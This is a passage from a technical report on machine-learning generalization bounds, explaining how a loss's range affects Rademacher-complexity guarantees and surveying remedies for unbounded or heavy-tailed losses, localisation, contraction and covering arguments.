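In 2002, Bartlett and Mendelson proved a margin bound of this kind for any loss that takes values between 0 and 1, has a bounded slope, and is at least as large as the 0-1 loss. Under this report's definition of complexity, their complexity term is at least twice as large as the one here, because the contraction rule for complexities with an absolute value introduces a further factor of 2.

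### Squared error

If predictions and targets both lie in [0, B], they differ by at most B, so the squared error lies in [0, B²] and M = B². If they lie in [−B, B] instead, they can differ by as much as 2B, so M = 4B².

Mohri, in *Regression*, treats the general loss |h(x) − y|ᵖ. If the difference never exceeds D, the concentration term carries Dᵖ, and the complexity of the loss class is at most pDᵖ⁻¹ times that of the models. For squared error, the bound is then

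L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 4D R_n(H) + D² √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Mohri's slides use M for the largest prediction error, which is called D here. Copying that M unchanged into a formula where M is the range of the loss leaves out the required square.

Squaring the error can make the bound much looser. Suppose a model forecasts temperatures between 0 and 40 degrees Celsius and has 10,000 training examples. With squared error as the loss, M is 1,600 square degrees, and at δ = 0.05 the concentration term is 19.6 square degrees. Even if the training error and complexity term were both zero, the bound would guarantee only that the root-mean-square error is at most 4.4 degrees. With absolute error as the loss, M is 40 degrees and the concentration term is 0.49 degrees. But the two losses measure different things, and a model with a small average absolute error can still make a few very bad forecasts.

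The range is also valid only if the outputs stay inside the interval. A linear model can predict 70 degrees for an unusual input unless the engineer clips its output.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

An error rate counts every mistake equally. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) instead uses a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each possible prediction for each true class. The best prediction for an example is the one with the lowest expected cost.

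A dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository comes with such costs. The task is to identify trucks with a failing component in one particular system. Sending a truck for a needless check costs 10, and missing a faulty truck costs 500. If we take the cost of one needless check as the unit, the losses are 0, 1 and 50, so M = 50.

Checking every truck costs at most 1 per truck, so a model is only worth having if its average cost is below 1. The averages that matter for the decision are therefore in the bottom fiftieth of the loss range, because the rare, expensive mistake makes M equal to 50. With this M, 50,000 trucks and δ = 0.05, the concentration term alone is 0.27.

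The table lists the losses so far and the logistic loss, which is discussed below. The last column gives an upper bound on the complexity of the loss class in terms of R, the complexity of the models' outputs or scores. For the unequal costs, the factor of 25 comes from contraction, because the loss changes by at most 50 when the output changes by 2.

| Loss | Condition | M | Complexity of the loss class |
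|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | outputs +1 or −1 | 1 | R/2 |
| Ramp | width γ | 1 | at most R/γ |
| Squared error | outputs and targets in [0, B] | B² | at most 2B R |
| Squared error | outputs and targets in [−B, B] | 4B² | at most 4B R |
| Unequal costs, 1 and 50 | outputs +1 or −1 | 50 | at most 25R |
| Logistic | scores in [−B, B] | B | at most R |

### The price of the range in examples

The next table gives the concentration term M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for δ = 0.05.

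| n | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 50,000 | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.012 | 0.061 |

To find the sample size that brings the term down to a target ε, set it equal to ε and solve for n:

n = M² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and M = 1, this is about 15,000 examples. For M = 10 it is 1.5 million, and for the trucks it is 37 million. The required n is less sensitive to δ than to M. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 only doubles n, because the logarithm doubles. If the bound uses the empirical complexity, the last term becomes 3M √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), which raises the required n about elevenfold, to roughly 166,000 for M = 1.

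These figures cover the concentration term only. A sample that makes it negligible may still be far too small for the complexity term.

### Why rescaling the loss doesn't help

Dividing the loss by M to give it a range of 1 does not improve the bound, even though the concentration term is proportional to M. Multiplying every loss by a positive number c multiplies the test loss, the training loss and M by c. It also multiplies the complexity by c, as Sutherland shows directly from the definition. Every term in the inequality changes by the same factor, so the new inequality is equivalent to the original.

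If the temperature forecaster switches to Fahrenheit, every difference grows by a factor of 1.8 and every squared error by 3.24. M rises from 1,600 to 5,184, and the guaranteed root-mean-square error changes from 4.4 degrees Celsius to 8.0 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature difference.

The formula for n depends on M and ε only through the ratio M/ε. Estimating a loss with M = 10 to within 0.01 takes 1.5 million examples. Dividing the loss by 10 reduces M to 1, but the loss must then be estimated to within 0.001, which also takes 1.5 million. So M matters only relative to the loss values one cares about. An M of 50 would be harmless if typical truck costs were around 20, but it is a serious problem when they are below 1.

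Replacing the loss with one of a different shape can improve the bound, but the bound then applies to a different quantity. For example, absolute error is not a rescaled squared error, and the ramp loss is not a rescaled score.

### The range also limits the complexity term

M appears explicitly only in the concentration term, but it also sets a ceiling on the complexity term. Suppose that all losses lie in [a, b], with b − a = M. Subtract the midpoint (a + b)/2 from every loss, which leaves the complexity unchanged. Each shifted loss is now at most M/2 in absolute value, so no function can score more than M/2 against any signs. Therefore

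2R_S(G) ≤ M.

A class reaches this ceiling if it can produce every pattern of the extreme losses a and b on the sample. For any signs, the class then contains a function whose loss is b wherever the sign is plus and a wherever it is minus. Multiplied by the signs, this function's shifted losses average exactly M/2. The training loss is at least a, so the bound is at least a + M = b. The test loss cannot exceed b, so the bound is vacuous.

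The ceiling applies to the true complexity term, but estimates of that term can exceed it. For squared error with outputs and targets in [0, B], the estimate is 4B R_n(H). R_n(H) can be as large as B/2, which makes the estimate 2B², twice the ceiling of B². For the ramp loss, the estimate (2/γ) R_n(F) grows without limit as γ shrinks, although the true term never exceeds 1. A published complexity term of 1,000 for a classifier is therefore a sign of a loose estimate, and the true complexity could be close to its ceiling or well below it.

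For 0-1 loss, the concentration term rarely makes a bound vacuous. At δ = 0.05, it reaches 1 only when the sample has a single example. With 50,000 examples and a training error of 2%, the bound becomes vacuous only if the complexity term is at least 0.97. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2025), bounds that estimate a network's complexity from the size of its weights are rarely below 1 when computed with real values. With samples of the usual size, almost all of the excess above 1 must come from the complexity estimate.

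The same arithmetic holds for any M, because the concentration term divided by M doesn't depend on M. For the trucks, a concentration term of 0.27 is too small next to a maximum cost of 50 to make the bound vacuous, but it can still make the bound useless for deciding whether the model beats checking every truck.

### Common mistakes

**Taking M from the sample.** The largest loss in the training data can be far below the largest possible loss. Suppose a fixed model usually has a loss between 0 and 1, but has a loss of 1,000 on one example in 1,000. These rare examples add 1 to its test loss. A sample of 1,000 examples contains none of them with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. An engineer who then takes M = 1 from the data adds only 0.039 to a training loss that excludes the main source of risk. The resulting bound fails more than a third of the time, although it should fail at most 5% of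 the time. With the correct M of 1,000, the added term is 39, so the bound is valid but of little use.

A related mistake is to compute the range only for the trained model. The proof requires a range that holds for every model in H, including those that training would never choose.

If a loss can be negative, its range M differs from its largest absolute value. A model that sets prices might gain or lose up to 5 per sale, so its loss lies between −5 and 5 and M is 10. Using 5 would halve the concentration term and make the guarantee invalid. Overestimating the range keeps the guarantee valid but makes it looser than necessary. For example, the theorem of Sonoda and colleagues allows for losses of either sign, so applying it to an error rate doubles the concentration term, and making up for this takes four times as many examples. MLweb's margin bound defines M as an upper limit on the loss,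 which is correct only because that loss is never negative.

**A bound on cross-entropy generally can't use M = 1.** Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For two classes it is usually the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which keeps growing as a wrong score becomes more confident, so it has a finite range only if the scores are bounded. The University of Illinois notes consider a linear model whose weight vector has length at most B, with inputs of length at most 1. Its scores lie between −B and B, and the notes place the loss between 0 and ln 2 + B. The loss also lies in a slightly narrower interval, from ln(1 + e⁻ᴮ) to ln(1 + eᴮ), whose width is exactly B. For B = 10 and 10,000 examples, the concentration term is 0.12, ten times what M = 1 would give.

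The engineer can train on cross-entropy and then bound the error rate with M = 1, because the theorem holds for any training method. The bound uses the training error and the complexity of the 0-1 or ramp loss. The engineer can also replace the training error with the average training cross-entropy divided by ln 2, which is never smaller. A classifier that picks the most probable label makes a mistake only when it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2. IISc uses the same method for support vector machines, which train on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). The hinge loss has no upper limit, but it is never smaller than the ramp loss with γ = 1, so its training average can replace the average training ramp loss while M stays at 1. In both cases the guarantee covers the test error rate, not the test value of the loss used for training.

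## When the range is far larger than the typical loss, or infinite

Suppose a model, fixed in advance, has a loss of 0 on almost every example but 1,000 on one in 100,000. Its test loss is 0.01. With M = 1,000, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the concentration term is 12.2, more than a thousand times the test loss. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take 15 billion examples. Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, objects to McDiarmid's inequality because it depends in full on the worst case, however rare that case is.

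A large M can also reflect a real risk that the training sample doesn't reveal. Suppose a model has a loss of 1,000 when it fails and 0 otherwise. If it fails on one example in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 contains no failures with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the training loss is then 0. A model that fails on one example in 5,000 has a test loss of 0.2, but its training loss is still 0 about 14% of the time. An engineer who sees a training loss of 0 therefore can't tell which of the two models they have.

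This limits how far anyone can improve on 12.2 from the data alone. A model that fails on a fraction p of examples has no failures in the sample with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is above 5% as long as p is below 0.0003. Its test loss can be anything up to 0.30. A bound that uses only the sample and the range must therefore be at least 0.30 when the sample has no failures, because otherwise it would be too low more than 5% of the time for some of these models. This minimum is almost exactly M ln(1/δ)/n. Such a bound must therefore depend on M, but M can multiply a term that shrinks like 1/n instead of one that shrinks like 1/√n.

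*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists squared error and cross-entropy among the standard unbounded losses. When M is infinite, the minimum is infinite too, and any guarantee then needs an assumption about how often large losses occur.

### Clipping the loss

The simplest remedy is to choose a level T and count every loss above T as T. The test loss then splits into two parts:

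L(h) = E min(ℓ, T) + E max(ℓ − T, 0).

The Rademacher bound covers the loss clipped at T, with T replacing the range M. Clipping never increases the difference between two losses, so by the contraction lemma it doesn't raise the bound on the complexity term. The sample gives no guarantee about the expected excess above T.

With T = 1, the concentration term in the example is only 0.012, but the clipped loss averages 0.00001, and the other 99.9% of the test loss lies above T. Bounding the probability of exceeding T is not enough to fix this, because a loss of 1,000 that occurs with probability 1 in 100,000 still adds 0.01 to the average.

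A limit on the average squared loss is enough to limit the average excess above T. Since (ℓ − 2T)² is never negative, the excess is at most ℓ²/(4T). The average squared loss in the example is 10, so the two additions to the training loss are 0.0122T and 10/(4T). Their sum is smallest at T = 14.3, where it equals 0.35. This is much smaller than 12.2, but it requires knowing the figure of 10, which cannot be estimated from a clean sample because the squared losses there average 0. The smallest sum also shrinks like n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

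Sometimes the clipped loss is the one that matters, for instance when an insurer pays everything above T. The engineer can also change the model to prevent large losses, by clipping its outputs or, for a language model, smoothing its predictions. The guarantee then covers the changed model's full loss, so there is no excess to bound separately.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) warns that truncating the loss does not guarantee bounded Rademacher complexity when the inputs are unbounded. Taken literally, this is too strong, since losses between 0 and T have a complexity of at most T/2. But that bound does not shrink as the sample size n grows, and the usual bounds that do shrink often depend on the largest possible size of an input, which is infinite here.

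Another approach replaces the training average with median-of-means, which divides the sample into blocks, averages the loss within each block and takes the median of those averages. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) extends this to whole classes of functions, though with constants it describes as rather large. In our example the method would discard the most important evidence, because a bad case or two in the sample would affect only one or two blocks and leave the median at 0.

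### Using the variance

The concentration term, as the proof showed, allows for the worst-case variance of M²/4. In the example that is 250,000, while the actual variance is only 10. Bernstein's inequality makes use of the difference. If the losses of a fixed model have standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + σ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ) + M ln(1/δ) / (3n).

This bound follows from Bennett's inequality, and Maurer and Pontil (2009) state it under Bennett's name for M = 1 in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. In the example, the two added terms are 0.077 and 0.100, which total about 0.18.

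This is below the minimum of 0.30, which is possible only because we supplied the variance. For a loss that is either 0 or 1,000, a variance of 10 means that either about one example in 100,000 fails or nearly every example does, so the variance almost determines the failure rate.

Putting an estimate of the variance into the formula instead would not give the engineer a valid bound. On a clean sample the estimate is 0, and setting σ = 0 leaves 0.10. The model that fails on one example in 5,000 has a test loss of 0.2, which is above 0.10, and its sample is clean 14% of the time.

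Maurer and Pontil show how to do this properly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation is at most the sample standard deviation plus M √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ). Here, with half of the 5% set aside for this step, an observed standard deviation of 0 shows only that the true one is at most 27. Combining this with Bernstein's inequality gives their empirical Bernstein bound, where V is the sample variance:

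L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7M ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 is the 1/3 from Bernstein's inequality plus 2 for the uncertainty about the variance. If the sample contains no bad cases, the bound is 0.86. This is nearly five times the figure for a known variance, but it requires knowing only M and is within a factor of three of the minimum. If the sample contains one bad case, the training loss is 0.1, V is 100 and the bound rises to 1.2.

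The method works much better when the sample contains a reasonable number of the high-loss mistakes. Take the trucks from the previous section, with M = 50, and suppose a fixed model orders a needless check for 5% of trucks and misses a fault in 1 of every 1,000 trucks. Its average loss is 0.10 and its variance is 2.54. With 50,000 trucks, Bernstein's inequality gives 0.018 instead of the earlier 0.27. The empirical version gives about 0.028, because the sample contains around 50 missed faults, enough to estimate the variance well.

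For a whole class, the corresponding result is an inequality of Talagrand's for the worst gap Φ(S), with constants that Bousquet later improved. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, use it in a form equivalent to the following. If every model's loss has a variance of at most σ², then with probability at least 1 − δ

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √( 2(σ² + 2M E Φ(S)) ln(1/δ) / n ) + M ln(1/δ) / (3n).

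M still appears under the square root, but there it is multiplied by E Φ(S), which shrinks as n grows if the class is learnable. Splitting the root and applying symmetrisation gives, for any fixed α > 0,

Φ(S) ≤ 2(1 + α) R_n(G) + σ √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ) + (1/3 + 1/α) M ln(1/δ) / n.

M now appears only in the 1/n term, but the factor on the complexity is larger. With α = 1, the bound in the example is 4R_n(G) + 0.48 for a class in which every variance is at most 10, compared with 2R_n(G) + 12.2 from McDiarmid's inequality.

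Requiring σ² to cover every model is a serious restriction, because a class flexible enough to contain good models usually contains terrible ones too. If we know only the range, we have to take σ = M/2, and the middle term becomes M √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), which is the concentration term we started with.

Maurer and Pontil's empirical bound for infinite classes avoids this problem because it uses each model's own sample variance. They also propose choosing the model that minimises training loss plus a multiple of √(V/n), which favours models whose losses vary little. But the constants are larger than those in the bound for a single model. On a clean sample in the example, the added term is 7.9 even if the class contains only one model.

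### Measuring only the good part of the class

A training algorithm that works will not return a terrible model, so terrible models should not count towards the complexity. Local Rademacher complexity therefore counts only the models close to the best one in the class.

Let h* be the model in H with the lowest test loss, and let g_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h*, z) be the excess loss of h on example z. The method needs a constant B such that, for every h in H,

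E g_h² ≤ B E g_h.

In words, a model whose average loss is almost as low as the best must also have nearly the same loss as h* on most examples. Squared error satisfies the condition if the class is convex (any weighted average of two models is also in the class) and no prediction is off by more than 1. To see why, expand the excess loss:

(h − y)² − (h* − y)² = (h − h*)² + 2(h − h*)(h* − y).

The last term has a nonnegative average, since otherwise moving slightly from h* towards h would lower the test loss. So E(h − h*)² ≤ E g_h. The excess loss is also at most 2|h − h*| in absolute value, which gives B = 4.

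Error rates can violate the condition badly. Suppose that 51% of labels are +1, whatever the input. The model that always predicts +1 has an error rate of 49%, and the one that always predicts −1 has an error rate of 51%. Their losses differ by 1 on every example, so E g_h² is 1, but E g_h is only 0.02. B would therefore have to be at least 50, and the required B grows without limit as the share of +1 labels approaches 50%.

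When the condition holds, we can narrow down where the trained model lies. Let ψ(r) be an upper limit on B times the Rademacher complexity of the excess losses with E g_h² ≤ r. Suppose we already know that the trained model belongs to this set. Its training loss is no higher than that of h*, so its excess test loss comes from sampling noise and is at most about ψ(r)/B, ignoring constants. By the condition, its E g_h² is then at most about ψ(r). If ψ(r) is smaller than r, the trained model must lie in a smaller set than we assumed, and we can repeat the argument with ψ(r) in place of r. The process stops at the fixed point r*, the positive solution of

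ψ(r*) = r*.

The theorem requires ψ to grow no faster than √r, which ensures that there is exactly one such solution.

For linear models with d weights, ψ(r) is √(rd/n), up to constants. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, d/n is 0.001. Applying ψ repeatedly from r = 1, which covers the whole class, gives 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024, 0.0015 and so on, approaching the fixed point r* = d/n = 0.001. The first value, √(d/n), is what the complexity of the whole class would give. The fixed point is its square, so the rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n.

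The theorem in *Local Rademacher complexities* then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess test loss of the model with the lowest training loss is at most

705 r*/B + (22M + 27B) ln(1/δ) / n.

The 22 is twice the theorem's 11 because the difference between two losses can range over an interval of width 2M. Again, M appears only in a 1/n term.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful for most practical purposes. In the linear example, 705 r* is 0.7, while twice the square root of d/n is 0.06. The fixed-point term becomes the smaller of the two only when n exceeds about 120,000 times d. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson attribute the 705 to a limitation of their proof and say that a different part of their theorem would have given 7 if it had applied. With 7, n would only need to exceed about 12 times d.

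The class and the condition both affect how close the rate comes to 1/n. For models built from a kernel, the paper bounds r* using the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, r* is of order (log n)/n. In the worst case it is of order 1/√n, and localisation does not improve the rate.

The engineer can compute an upper limit on r* from the sample, at least for classes such as these, but the constant B has to come from a mathematical argument about the loss and the class. The argument for squared error does not apply directly to neural networks of a fixed size, because the average of two such networks is generally not a network of that size.

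Localisation bounds the gap between the trained model's test loss and that of h*, the best model in its class. Bounding the test loss itself also requires an estimate of h*'s test loss, and sampling error in that estimate generally brings back a 1/√n term.

A version for the losses themselves avoids the comparison with h*. Losses between 0 and M always satisfy E ℓ² ≤ M E ℓ, so B = M. But this doesn't make the bound useful in the example with the rare loss, where the 1/n term alone is 6.3 even with the paper's better constants and a factor of 2 on the training loss.

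According to *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?* (2025), the fixed points have given the best known theoretical estimates of the required sample size since the early 2000s, and researchers have also used them for heavy-tailed problems.

### Smooth losses with a small average

Squared error also flattens out near its minimum, whether or not the class is convex, so small changes in a good prediction barely affect the loss. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) uses this property to get faster rates when the training loss is small.

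Bounds for smooth losses require the slope of the loss to change at a rate of at most β as the prediction changes. For squared error β is 2, however large the predictions are. If the loss is also nonnegative, its slope at any point is at most √(4βℓ), where ℓ is the loss there. If the slope were steeper, the loss would fall below zero before it could level off.

The contraction argument in the previous section multiplied the complexity of the models by the steepest slope anywhere. Among models with small losses, the relevant slope is much smaller. Write R for the largest empirical complexity of H on any sample of size n (defined with an absolute value). With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

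L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + C [ √L_S(h) ( √β (log n)^1.5 R + √( M ln(1/δ) / n ) ) + β (log n)³ R² + M ln(1/δ) / n ].

If R shrinks like 1/√n and the training loss is zero, the bound shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. As the training loss grows, the bound moves back towards the 1/√n rate. The faster rate depends on the loss being smooth. For the hinge loss, which has a corner, the excess loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n even if some model in the class has zero test loss.

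Every quantity in this bound is known in advance or computable, although R usually needs an upper estimate. The difficulty is the constant C, which Srebro and colleagues prove only to be below 100,000. With 10,000 examples, (log n)³ adds another factor of about 780. The theorem therefore can't certify a particular model, though it does show how the error can shrink with n.

### Assuming that large losses are rare

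The remaining approach allows an infinite range but restricts how often large values occur. A random variable is sub-Gaussian if the probability of a large value falls at least as fast as it does for some normal distribution, and sub-exponential if it falls at least as fast as for some exponential distribution, which is a weaker requirement.

Kontorovich replaces the range in McDiarmid's inequality with a "subgaussian diameter" Δ. This is the smallest σ for which E exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where X is the distance between two independent examples, given a random sign. If replacing one example with another changes any model's loss by at most K times the distance between them, then 2KΔ replaces M in the concentration term. For examples drawn from a standard normal distribution, Δ is √2 even though the range is infinite.

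Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, extend this kind of result to sub-exponential variables. They measure the tail of a variable Z by its sub-exponential norm, the largest value of (E|Z|ᵖ)^(1/p)/p over all p above 1. Their Rademacher bound assumes, as above, that losses change by at most K times the distance between examples. Its last term is

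16e K N √( ln(1/δ) / n ),

where N is the sub-exponential norm of the size of an example. This covers linear regression with unbounded inputs and targets, provided that the weights are limited and the loss is something like absolute error. Since 16e is about 43, the term is smaller than the range-based one only if M is more than about 60 times KN. They note that a longer argument would improve the constant.

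These conditions suit measurements with normal or exponential noise, but they suit a rare disaster less well. In our example, a lemma of Maurer and Pontil shows that the sub-exponential norm is at most 64, and their basic inequality then reduces 12.2 only to about 6.1. The norm depends on the logarithm of the disaster's probability, so making the disaster ten times rarer lowers the upper bound on the norm only from 64 to 53. Another of their inequalities, whose main term uses the fourth moment, E|Z|⁴, gives about 1.5.

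Moment conditions fit the example better. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) requires only that some moment E ℓᵅ with α > 1 be finite for each model. One of its motivating cases is importance weighting, which multiplies each loss by a ratio of probabilities to correct for a sample drawn from the wrong distribution. This ratio can be very large for a few data points.

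Cortes and colleagues' proof turns an unbounded loss into many 0-1 losses, each recording whether the loss exceeds a threshold t. The expected value of a nonnegative loss is the area under the curve of P(ℓ > t). Relative deviation bounds limit how far an event's true frequency exceeds its frequency in the sample, divided by the square root of the true frequency, so they are tighter for rare events. Adding up the differences over all thresholds gives a bound on L(h) − L_S(h) in which √(E ℓ²) replaces M, along with a logarithmic factor. In the example it comes to about 0.45. Vapnik had published one-sided versions in 1998, but Cortes and colleagues found the proofs incorrect or incomplete.

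Their bound measures complexity by counting the patterns that the threshold events can produce on a sample, much as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improves the results and points out that Rademacher complexity could replace this count.

A result from October 2026 keeps the familiar form of the Rademacher bound. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, assume that losses are nonnegative and that E ℓᵖ ≤ m for every model in the class, for some p between 1 and 2. For p = 2 they obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

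L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + 2R_n(G) + √( 2m ln(1/δ) / n ).

The bound doesn't contain M, even in a 1/n term. It only has to cover samples whose training loss is far below the expected loss, and a nonnegative loss can never pull the training average below zero. If we remove one example and choose the model with the largest gap (expected loss minus training loss) on the rest, putting the example back lowers that model's gap by its loss on the example, divided by n. The chosen model doesn't depend on the example, so the moment condition limits the average size of this effect, whereas McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on its largest size.

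With m = 10, the last term in the example is 0.077. But m has to bound the moment of every model in H. If even one model incurs the loss of 1,000 on 1% of examples, m is at least 10,000 and the term is at least 2.4. Such a model matters less in the approach of Cortes and colleagues, because each model's allowance depends on its own moment.

For p below 2 the variance may be infinite, and the last term shrinks like n to the power −(p − 1)/p. With p = 1.5, halving that term takes eight times as many examples. No comparable guarantee limits how far the training average can exceed the test loss, since a single enormous loss can push the average far above it.

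The next table compares the methods on a clean sample from the single fixed model of the example, whose true test loss is 0.01.

| Method | What replaces M | Can the sample confirm it? | Added to training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | nothing | M is known in advance | 12.2 |
| Sub-exponential condition, basic version | sub-exponential norm | no | 6.1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | sample standard deviation, with M in a 1/n term | yes, given M | 0.86 |
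| Relative deviation | square root of the model's average squared loss | no | 0.45 |
| Clipping at T = 14.3 | T, plus the expected excess above T | not the excess | 0.35 |
| Bernstein | standard deviation, with M in a 1/n term | only through empirical Bernstein | 0.18 |
| Eshima and colleagues, p = 2 | square root of a limit on the average squared loss | no | 0.077 |

The two entries below 0.30 are smaller than the minimum for a bound based only on the sample and the range, so part of their precision must come from the assumed moment. An average squared loss of at most 10 implies, before anyone collects data, that the test loss is at most √10, or about 3.2. An engineer with good grounds for such a limit, perhaps from years of accident records, should use it. If the only evidence is the clean sample, 0.86 is the smallest figure in the table that the engineer can defend.

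When disasters are the main concern, average loss may also be the wrong thing to bound. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst cases, where the fraction of cases counted is chosen in advance. In the example, it is 10 for the worst thousandth of cases, while the overall average is 0.01. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) develops theory for learning with this measure when losses are heavy-tailed, and describes earlier guarantees for that case as largely missing.

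## Bounding the complexity of a class with finitely many parameters

The choice of loss determines M and therefore the concentration term. The complexity term, 2R_n(G), is usually too hard to compute, so people bound it from above using known properties of the class, such as the number of models, parameters or possible labellings, or the size of the weights. The examples below use n = 50,000 and M = 1 unless otherwise stated.

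### Removing the loss

G mixes the models with the loss, and the contraction lemma separates them. Suppose that, whatever the label, changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most K times that amount. Such a loss is called K-Lipschitz. Then

R_S(G) ≤ K R_S(H),

where R_S(H) is the complexity of the predictions themselves. The slopes used earlier for the ramp, squared and logistic losses came from this lemma, which Bartlett and Mendelson credit to Ledoux and Talagrand.

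Sutherland proves it by changing one example at a time. Dividing the loss by K reduces the problem to a slope of at most 1. Now fix the signs of every example except the first, and let rest(h) be the part of model h's score that comes from those other examples. Let φ be the loss on the first example as a function of the prediction. The first sign is plus half the time and minus half the time, so the average of the two best scores is half the largest value, over pairs of models h and h′, of

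φ(h(x₁)) − φ(h′(x₁)) + rest(h) + rest(h′).

Because φ has a slope of at most 1, the first two terms add up to at most |h(x₁) − h′(x₁)|. Exchanging h and h′ changes neither this absolute value nor the remaining terms, so we can call the model with the larger prediction at x₁ h and drop the absolute value signs. This gives the same expression as using the raw prediction in place of its loss. Replacing one prediction with its loss therefore cannot raise the complexity, and n such replacements turn the class of predictions into the class of losses. Each example can have its own φ, which is necessary because the labels differ.

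For the temperature forecaster, whose predictions and targets lie between 0 and 40 degrees, absolute error has a slope of 1 and squared error has a slope of up to 80. If the predictions have a complexity of 0.1 degrees, the complexity term is at most 0.2 degrees for absolute error and 16 square degrees for squared error.

The 0-1 loss of a real-valued score isn't Lipschitz for any K, because it jumps by 1 as the score passes through zero. Margin bounds use the ramp loss because it replaces the jump with a slope of 1/γ. If the models output only +1 or −1, the loss class has half the Rademacher complexity of the output class, as we saw earlier, but we still need one of the methods below to bound the output class's complexity.

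### Counting the models

If the class contains only N models, Massart's lemma gives

2R_S(G) ≤ M √( 2 ln N / n ).

To prove it, shift the losses so that they lie between −M/2 and M/2, which leaves the complexity unchanged. For one model, the score against random signs is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, each in an interval of width at most M/n. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(t × score) is then at most exp( t²M²/(8n) ) for every t > 0. The exponential of the largest score is at most the sum of the exponentials of all N scores, so

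exp( t R_S(G) ) ≤ N exp( t²M²/(8n) ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives R_S(G) ≤ (ln N)/t + tM²/(8n). The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, and their sum is then M √( ln N / (2n) ). Doubling this gives the lemma.

Every class stored on a computer is finite. If a model has d parameters of b bits each, its class contains N distinct models, where N is at most 2^(bd). *Learning In Practice* (2019) gives this count for linear models. With 32-bit parameters, ln N is at most 22.2d. The complexity term is then at most 0.30 for d = 100 and at most 30 for d = 1 million, although the true term cannot exceed M = 1. The bound drops below 1 only when there are more than about 44 examples per parameter.

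These figures are proportional to M. For the trucks, whose costs range from 0 to 50, the figure for 100 parameters rises from 0.30 to 15. But a useful model must have an average cost of less than 1 per truck.

For a finite class, it is better to skip Rademacher complexity and directly use the union bound, the sum over models that we applied to the coin-tossers. It adds

M √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) )

to the training loss and covers both the complexity and the concentration terms. For 100 parameters and δ = 0.05, it comes to 0.15, half of Massart's figure. The factor of 2 comes from symmetrisation.

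In *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, Sutherland (2025) calls the Rademacher result only "a tiny bit worse" than the direct one for bounding how far the model with the lowest training loss falls short of the best in the class. The direct bound used there gives the best model the same large allowance as the N candidates, although the best model needs less because it is fixed in advance. If we give half of δ to the best model and half to the N candidates together, the direct bound for 100 parameters falls from 0.30 to 0.155, and the factor of about 2 between the two bounds returns.

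Counting works for any bounded loss, including the 0-1 loss, but it treats two models as separate even if they differ only in the last bit of one weight. Storing the same 100 parameters in 64 bits raises Massart's bound from 0.30 to 0.42, even though the class can do almost nothing new.

### Covering the parameter space

A cover avoids this by counting nearby models once. Suppose the parameter vectors w have length at most B. An ε-cover is a finite set of vectors such that every w is within a distance ε of at least one of them, and

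(1 + 2B/ε)^d

vectors are enough. To see this, pick vectors in the ball one after another, each more than ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every w is then within ε of a chosen vector, since otherwise we could have added it. Balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen vectors do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius B + ε/2. Their number is therefore at most the ratio of the volumes, which is ((B + ε/2)/(ε/2))^d.

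The loss must also vary smoothly with the parameters. Suppose that moving the parameters a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Λr. For a linear model with inputs of length at most C and a K-Lipschitz loss, Λ = KC. Every model's losses are then within Λε of those of a model in the cover, so its score against the signs is within Λε too. Applying Massart's lemma to the cover gives

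2R_S(G) ≤ 2Λε + M √( 2d ln(1 + 2B/ε) / n ).

A smaller ε reduces the first term, and it raises the second only through a logarithm. Setting ε = B/√n gives

2R_S(G) ≤ 2ΛB/√n + M √( 2d ln(1 + 2√n) / n ).

Since 2 ln(1 + 2√n) is close to ln(4n), the second term shrinks like √(d ln n / n). With d = 100 and ΛB = 1, the total is 0.009 + 0.156, or about 0.17. This is below the 0.30 obtained by counting 32-bit models, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of bits.

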